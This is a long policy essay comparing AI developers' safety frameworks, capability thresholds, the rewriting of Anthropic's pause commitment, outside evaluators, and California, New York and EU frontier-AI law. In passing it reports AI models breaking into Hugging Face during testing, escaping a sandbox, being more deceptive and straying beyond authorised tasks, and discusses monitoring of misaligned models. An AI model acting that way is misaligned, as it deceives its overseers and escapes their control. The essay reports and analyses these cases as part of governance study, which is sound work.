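| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
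| OpenAI, Critical | Help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without people | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Stronger security, and a safety case before general release |

OpenAI's Critical level differs most from the others because it can require safeguards while the company is still training a model. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in 2026, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, OpenAI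 had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI now requires monitoring that checks every token during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), this adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

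### One set of results under three schemes

Suppose a developer's new model outscores virologists on written questions, but nobody has tested it in a laboratory. Novices who use it to plan an attack score 2.5 times as high as novices with only the internet, though the margin of error is wide. Trained biologists report that it speeds up some of their work, but they would still need a specialist to design a new weapon.

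Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have shown that this model was safely below the novice threshold, so it would have applied ASL-3. It would still apply ASL-3 today, because it automatically does so for any model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It would place the model below the threshold for novel weapons because the team still needs its specialist.

OpenAI would probably treat the model as High, as it did with ChatGPT agent on similarly inconclusive evidence. It would add safeguards before release, but would have no clear reason to call the model Critical.

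Google DeepMind would first check whether the results had triggered an alert. If they had, it would need to judge how much expected harm the model could add, which depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much damage they could do. Two assessors could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the model had reached the critical level. The alert reduces this problem because the company can start preparing safeguards before it decides whether the model has reached that level.

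The schemes differ more if the biologists instead finish their design work in a third of the usual time but still need the specialist. The model might then cross the higher threshold under Anthropic's 2025 wording, because it substantially accelerates an existing process, but it would not under the 2026 wording. OpenAI would ask whether the work led to a highly dangerous new threat, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the team counts as having low to medium resources.

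Anthropic faced a similar case in June 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was still below the threshold for novel weapons. It had revised that threshold on 26 May because it thought the new wording reflected the threat more accurately. Anthropic had interpreted the 2025 wording to mean that a model could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Under that wording, the argument that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold would have been stronger, though not conclusive.

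### Whether thresholds force preparation

Advocates of thresholds argue that promising safeguards in advance forces a company to start building them before it knows exactly when it will need them. Anthropic's record supports this. In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, the company published plans for real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, access controls and rapid responses to jailbreaks. Its 2025 safeguards closely followed these plans. A company that began only after a worrying test result would have had to delay its model or release it unprotected.

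Anthropic first activated ASL-3 as a precaution, sixteen months before it judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the non-novel threshold. If it had waited for such a firm judgement, it could have sold several generations of increasingly capable models without any blocking classifiers.

However, this does not prove that the threshold caused the preparation. Anthropic already wanted to stop jailbreaks and had commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. Other companies also added biological safeguards in 2025, but the leading ones had adopted similar frameworks, so their actions don't show what companies would have done without thresholds. The strongest evidence that the threshold mattered is the timing of Anthropic's plans, which it published as part of the policy itself.

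### Whether anyone can measure a threshold

Critics reply that the thresholds are too vague to measure. "Significantly help" could mean a 50% better chance of success or a tenfold one. In 2025, Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how to choose a threshold. It used a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government institutes and other companies. There are good reasons not to publish such a list, but the public cannot check a model against it. By February 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected (quoted in *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*).

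Saturated tests cannot distinguish one recent model from another, and neither can the ASL-3 label, which Anthropic now applies by default. The safety-level scheme therefore needs a good test for the next threshold, but the published evidence on novel weapons depends mainly on expert judgement.

Tests also have to give warning well before a model becomes dangerous, so the first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and it dropped the requirement in 2024. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of getting better answers, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Such omissions make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that these had hidden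 much ability.

If a safeguard applies only above a certain level of capability, underestimating a model can leave the safeguard off when the company needs it. Constantin reports that in 2026, OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the unreleased model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

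The best-documented dispute over a threshold concerns AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that automate this research well enough to double the speed of overall AI progress. If a year of progress normally matched the gain from a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double speed would match the gain from an 81-fold increase. Anthropic has redefined this threshold several times and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

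The outside evaluator METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days later, on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. A threshold that takes account of expected progress gives earlier warning, but outsiders cannot test a model to check whether the company has met it.

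Discrete levels are also a poor fit for gradual improvement. Suppose uplift grows by 20% with each release, so that four successive models score 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9 times. A threshold of 2.8 would leave the third model with ordinary safeguards and give the fourth the full set, even though uplift grew at the same rate throughout. In March 2025, Anthropic concluded that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below.

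Companies still need some threshold, because they have to decide whether to release each model. They can make the steps between levels smaller by tightening individual safeguards as capability grows, or set an early alert as Google DeepMind does, but neither change would make the capability measurements more accurate.

The precautionary rule dealt with much of this uncertainty for known weapons because Anthropic could act without locating the threshold precisely. This precaution was practical partly because the classifiers needed little computing power. Security that could resist leading state hackers would cost far more and slow research, so acting on suspicion would be much harder to justify for novel weapons. A company near that threshold would need better measurements than ASL-3 required, and it would have a stronger financial reason to read ambiguous results as reassuring.

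## Whether companies hold to their own thresholds

A capability threshold is useful only if the company acts when a model crosses it. The fourth of the six assumptions is that the company will do so, and it is hard to rely on. An if-then commitment is a promise to accept a disadvantage later, made by a company whose rivals may have promised nothing. The same company judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can also rewrite the promise.

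### The 2023 dispute

People were arguing about this within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a better version of the pause in AI development that campaigners were then demanding. Hubinger works at Anthropic and helped draft its policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to adopt that condition. He thought companies would accept limits on future models more readily than limits on current ones, because they would be giving up only possible gains. Once most companies had agreed, he argued, governments could force the reckless minority to follow.

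In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (2023) compared the policies with practice in older dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years. Anthropic gave no comparable figure and called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. After an accident, nobody could therefore tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. Campos also found no systematic method for discovering risks that the company had not thought of.

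Campos's most lasting objection was to what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company exceed its own limits because less careful rivals are moving ahead. He argued that any developer could use it, since they all consider themselves one of the good ones. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weak version, but the group that later became METR was offering companies a broader one.

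Hubinger replied that he also thought the existing policies were insufficient, but that the main question was whether adopting them would make stronger regulation easier to pass later. Campos doubted there would be time to strengthen weak rules. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* took a position between them, arguing that voluntary policies could reduce risk considerably but could not replace regulation.

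Hubinger was right that lawmakers would build on the companies' policies, as California and New York have done. But he was too optimistic in seeing a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would one day force it to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a prediction market on that question stood at about 0% by April 2026.

### What Anthropic dropped, and what replaced it

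Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that this implied the company would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing protections and promised to maintain ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what others do. It turned the stronger protections it had expected to need for later models into recommendations for the whole industry.

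The old promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any case in which a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Even then, Anthropic held itself to a high standard by default and could lower it if others were careless. Since February the default has been a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

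One of the three things that replaced the promise to pause is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed targets for the projects.

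Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover the most worrying internal models as well as public ones, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Outside experts must review a report in certain circumstances.

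Finally, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every leading competitor has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

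The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but fell short of that threshold would not trigger either commitment.

Campos had similarly suggested in 2023 that companies separately publish what would make AI safe, and promise to follow it if all their large competitors did so under reliable enforcement. Anthropic has now published separate recommendations and made some of the conditional promises, but there is no enforcement.

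Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress in Washington. Third, the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and says reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy.

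### When a lone pause reduces risk

A collective-action problem underlies these reasons, like the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears over classifiers. Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that needs better safeguards. Each can pause until the safeguards are ready or continue without them. The invented numbers below are each company's gains, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
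|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

A promise can change A's choice if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. If A would lose 2 in reputation by continuing, it does better to pause whatever B does. But B has promised nothing, so B continues and A gets 0. The penalty also has to grow with the gain from continuing alone. If continuing alone becomes worth 10, A will accept the loss of reputation and continue whenever it expects B to pause.

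A conditional promise can work better. If A will pause only for as long as B does, B gets 3 by pausing and 1 by not pausing, so it pauses. But A must be able to see what B is doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies.

The table shows what the companies gain, but a pause that is bad for A may still be good for everyone else. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack, 50 with A's model and 50 with B's. Each attacker succeeds with probability a using A's model and b using B's. If A withdraws its model, a share s of its 50 attackers move to B and the rest give up. The expected number of successful attacks changes by 50 × (s × b − a), so the pause reduces risk whenever s is smaller than a/b.

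| Illustrative case | Success with A's model | Success with B's model | Share who switch | Expected attacks before | Expected attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is safer, many switch | 1% | 3% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| A is safer, few switch | 1% | 3% | 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Both are equally dangerous, all switch | 2% | 2% | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A is far ahead, all switch | 3% | 0.5% | 100% | 1.75 | 0.5 |

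In this model, a pause by A alone backfires only if A's product is the safer one and enough attackers move to B. The pause helps most when A's model can do things that B's cannot, because attackers who switch then get much less help. Anthropic may sometimes be in that position. Mowshowitz described it in April as arguably in the lead, and in August the company wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

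The calculation leaves out the longer-term effects that Anthropic stresses most. A company that pauses may lose the money, staff and influence it needs for safety research, while the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". But GovAI notes that a pause would credibly signal danger and might push governments to solve the collective problem. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there is little evidence about which effect would be larger.

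### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies and later led Anthropic's rewrite, which he doesn't regard as a reluctant retreat. He argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to write good binding rules years in advance, so a company may be bound to a burdensome measure that does little for safety.

He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement by putting staff under pressure to find that models had not crossed the higher thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have meant very burdensome safeguards or a pause. He thinks staff can describe the risks more honestly without that pressure.

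Karnofsky believes targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks drove real work across Anthropic because people could see how to reach it. Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers within a couple of years looked hopeless, so that goal gave them little to work towards. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. He expects that in the present political climate a pause would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

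The point about distorted judgement is the strongest of these and the most awkward for Anthropic. If commercial pressure can distort a company's view of whether its model is dangerous, the company could remove the penalty, as Anthropic did, or let someone else make the judgement. Removing the penalty makes honest reporting easier but gives the company less reason to act on what it reports.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

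The GovAI analysts disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option. They also valued the new information about internal models, which no other frontier company published in such a structured way.

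They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but if Anthropic admits to high risk in a risk report and justifies the release anyway, it will attract much less attention. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic could have made some promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level.

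GovAI also argued that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since done more of this, proposing in June that the government be able to block dangerous releases.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to be honest and should still face consequences. He first argues that the company made a promise, or knowingly let people believe it had. In 2023, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Anthropic can point to the written exception and its right to revise the policy. But Drake Thomas, one of its employees, conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the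 commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

The next premise is that people relied on that impression. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that Anthropic's staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that it had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation. He said the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that lawmakers could adopt them.

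Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic should lose some trust even if the change was correct. He argues that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise, so if critics let the change pass, every later promise would be easier to break. Neither he nor Habryka thinks the company should have paused merely to keep its word, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. They object that Anthropic benefited from a commitment it was not going to keep.

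In a second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz judges it on its merits and finds nothing in it that automatically stops a release. In some situations, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety, but it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He points out that the policy's scenarios about competitors leave out the most likely one, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong rival has weaker safeguards. He assumes Anthropic would go ahead in that case.

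He also uses one of Karnofsky's arguments against him. Karnofsky says lawmakers find it easiest to require what companies already do or have promised to do. If so, a company that promises less also reduces what lawmakers can easily require.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of the rewrite's risk reports but has since changed his mind. After reading the August edition, he wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He now takes thresholds "seriously" but not "literally". He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if a harmless model technically crosses it, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if that model has not technically crossed the threshold. This reasonably describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved, but it means outsiders are trusting the companies' judgement rather than their rules.

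### What companies did when the cost arrived

One of the most disputed episodes came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic called it a "minor revision" to a footnote, and its reasoning about novices was defensible. But the timing raised the suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet it. The public cannot check this, because Anthropic has not disclosed how many employees the exclusion covers or whether it complied with the earlier wording.

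Anthropic had a second commitment to meet that month. Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) notes that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Hubinger has called this kind of criticism false, saying that the policy clearly specified the capability thresholds above ASL-3 and that Anthropic tested Opus 4 against them. He is right about the thresholds, but the company had not worked out the ASL-4 safeguards in any detail. Two months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to define each level in advance.

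Still, Anthropic did apply the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, despite the burden and before it had proof that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) that it had foreseen this possibility when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also blocked almost all biology questions to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after it had dropped its promise to pause. Both cases suggest that a company will accept moderately burdensome safeguards if they let it keep selling the model, but they don't show what it would do if safety required it to stop.

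OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions require more than a competitor having weaker safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

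The best evidence that a company will hold back a finished product also comes from OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Sceptics of voluntary standards would not have predicted that OpenAI would give up a launch in a very competitive market. But an unreliable model is also a poor product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to withhold it. OpenAI also continued developing models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

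Distrust of Anthropic has still grown. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement shows that the rewrite damaged Anthropic's reputation. The threat of such damage is supposed to make promises credible, but here the damage came after Anthropic had dropped the promise.

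Anthropic answers the complaint about pausing by saying that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as it clarified in April. Its policy adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing even outside the listed scenarios. In November it told Axios, for a report on employees' fears about unreleased models, that it may slow down or hold back. But every company is free to pause, so a rival deciding whether to slow down learns little from hearing that Anthropic is.

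### Outside evaluators

One remedy is to let outsiders see the evidence. Anthropic's policy for this is fairly strong as written. Reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the staff who do the review cannot have close personal ties to anyone there. They must not disclose confidential details but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

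The weakness of this review is that it is compulsory only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, but it did not request one for the August report. Reviews may also concern models that customers have already replaced, because the reports are published every three to six months and Mowshowitz observed in April that new models were appearing about every two months.

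Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded the role of outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

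METR's best guess in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk from misaligned models low as of July. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

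Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish what it finds. Publishing may be enough to make a broken promise more damaging to the company, by exposing it sooner and with better evidence. But the agreed scope of a review can leave out the part of the company where the problem is, and a delayed report may appear after the release it should have informed. A company that expects an embarrassing result can also decline to be reviewed.

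## Turning safety frameworks into law

The fifth of the six assumptions is that law brings in companies that would not act voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have chosen compliance-based regulation, which requires a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework but leaves much of the content to the company. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the state's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

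Lawmakers had stronger tools available. Under licensing, a company needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a product, as drug makers do. Under fixed technical rules, the law specifies the safeguard, for instance by requiring a biology classifier that stops 95% of a standard set of attacks. Under liability, companies choose their own precautions, and courts can make them pay or change their conduct after something goes wrong. Compliance-based regulation lets the state punish a company for breaking a promise even if no one has been hurt, but it doesn't require permission or any particular safeguard.

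California first considered a stricter law, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death, undergo yearly outside audits and keep a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which left out the audits and the kill switch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

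### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have to publish a safety framework.

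The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

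Information does not count if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. The statute is stricter on this point than the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both leave room to relax some safeguards if rivals are careless.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies "mitigations", uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and mitigations, and the law never mentions classifiers or filters. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments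 and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

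The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public records law, but from January 2027 the public will get a yearly summary without company names.

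A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report, makes a materially false statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A developer accused of making a false statement has a defence if it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

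### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word.

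The final version of New York's RAISE Act is weaker than the one the legislature passed in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protection.

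New York is still more demanding than California in a few ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also write further rules and require more reporting.

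Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up the safety and security chapter of that code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

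The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses this risk. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the chapter covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

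A company that signs the code must write a framework containing "a high-level description" of its measures for assessing and reducing systemic risk (quoted in METR, 2025). It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market (ALLAI, 2025). The regulator gets more information than the public, since the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to manage the risk.

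Companies have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. To encourage reporting, the European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

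Unlike the American statutes, the code lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among its examples of possible safeguards, though companies may use others instead.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among them, and notes that companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does so.

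| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Risk covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
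| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Input and output filters | Not named | Not named | Named as an example |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

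### A classifier switched off by mistake

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework to run a biology classifier on all customer traffic. In February 2027 a faulty setting turns the classifier off for some customers, and nobody notices until October. The company then finds no sign that anyone misused the model.

In California, the developer would probably have no incident to report, because nobody died or was injured and the model deceived no one. This might be true even if the logs showed that a customer had obtained detailed help with a weapon but had not yet used it. Read literally, the law counts misuse as a critical safety incident only once it has caused harm, and the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents.

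The attorney general could still seek a penalty because the company failed to follow its own framework. SB 53 does not say that the failure must be deliberate, and it does not say how to count violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.01% of the company's revenue, if the whole lapse counts as one violation, and about $240 million if each of the roughly 240 days counts separately.

The wording of the promise matters as much as the lapse. A competitor whose framework promised only "appropriate safeguards" could make the same mistake without clearly breaking it. If the company had also released a new model in June and stated that its classifiers covered all traffic, the statement would have been false, but the company could argue that it had reasonable grounds to believe it, especially if it had tested the system. It would lose that defence if it repeated the claim after October.

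If the users whose traffic went unfiltered were contractors helping to develop the model, as in Anthropic's actual lapse, their access would not count as deployment under California law. The attorney general's case would then depend even more on whether the developer had promised in its framework to protect that traffic.

New York defines incidents the same way, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply either. But because New York requires detail, companies would find a vague promise harder to defend, and a second violation could cost $3 million. The new office could also close this reporting gap by requiring companies to disclose failed safeguards.

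Under the EU's rules, the regulator would probably learn of the lapse. If the lapse caused no harm, it would not be a serious incident, but the code calls for a company to update its model report when it has reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The Commission could then demand information and, if it found a breach of the Act, impose a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or $300 million.

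All these reporting deadlines depend on the company finding the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a company must report an incident only once it knows about it, and that finding out is expensive. A developer that rarely checks its classifiers could miss a failure for years without breaking a reporting rule. The rule against breaking a framework is stronger in this respect, because the violation exists whether or not the company has noticed it.

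### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

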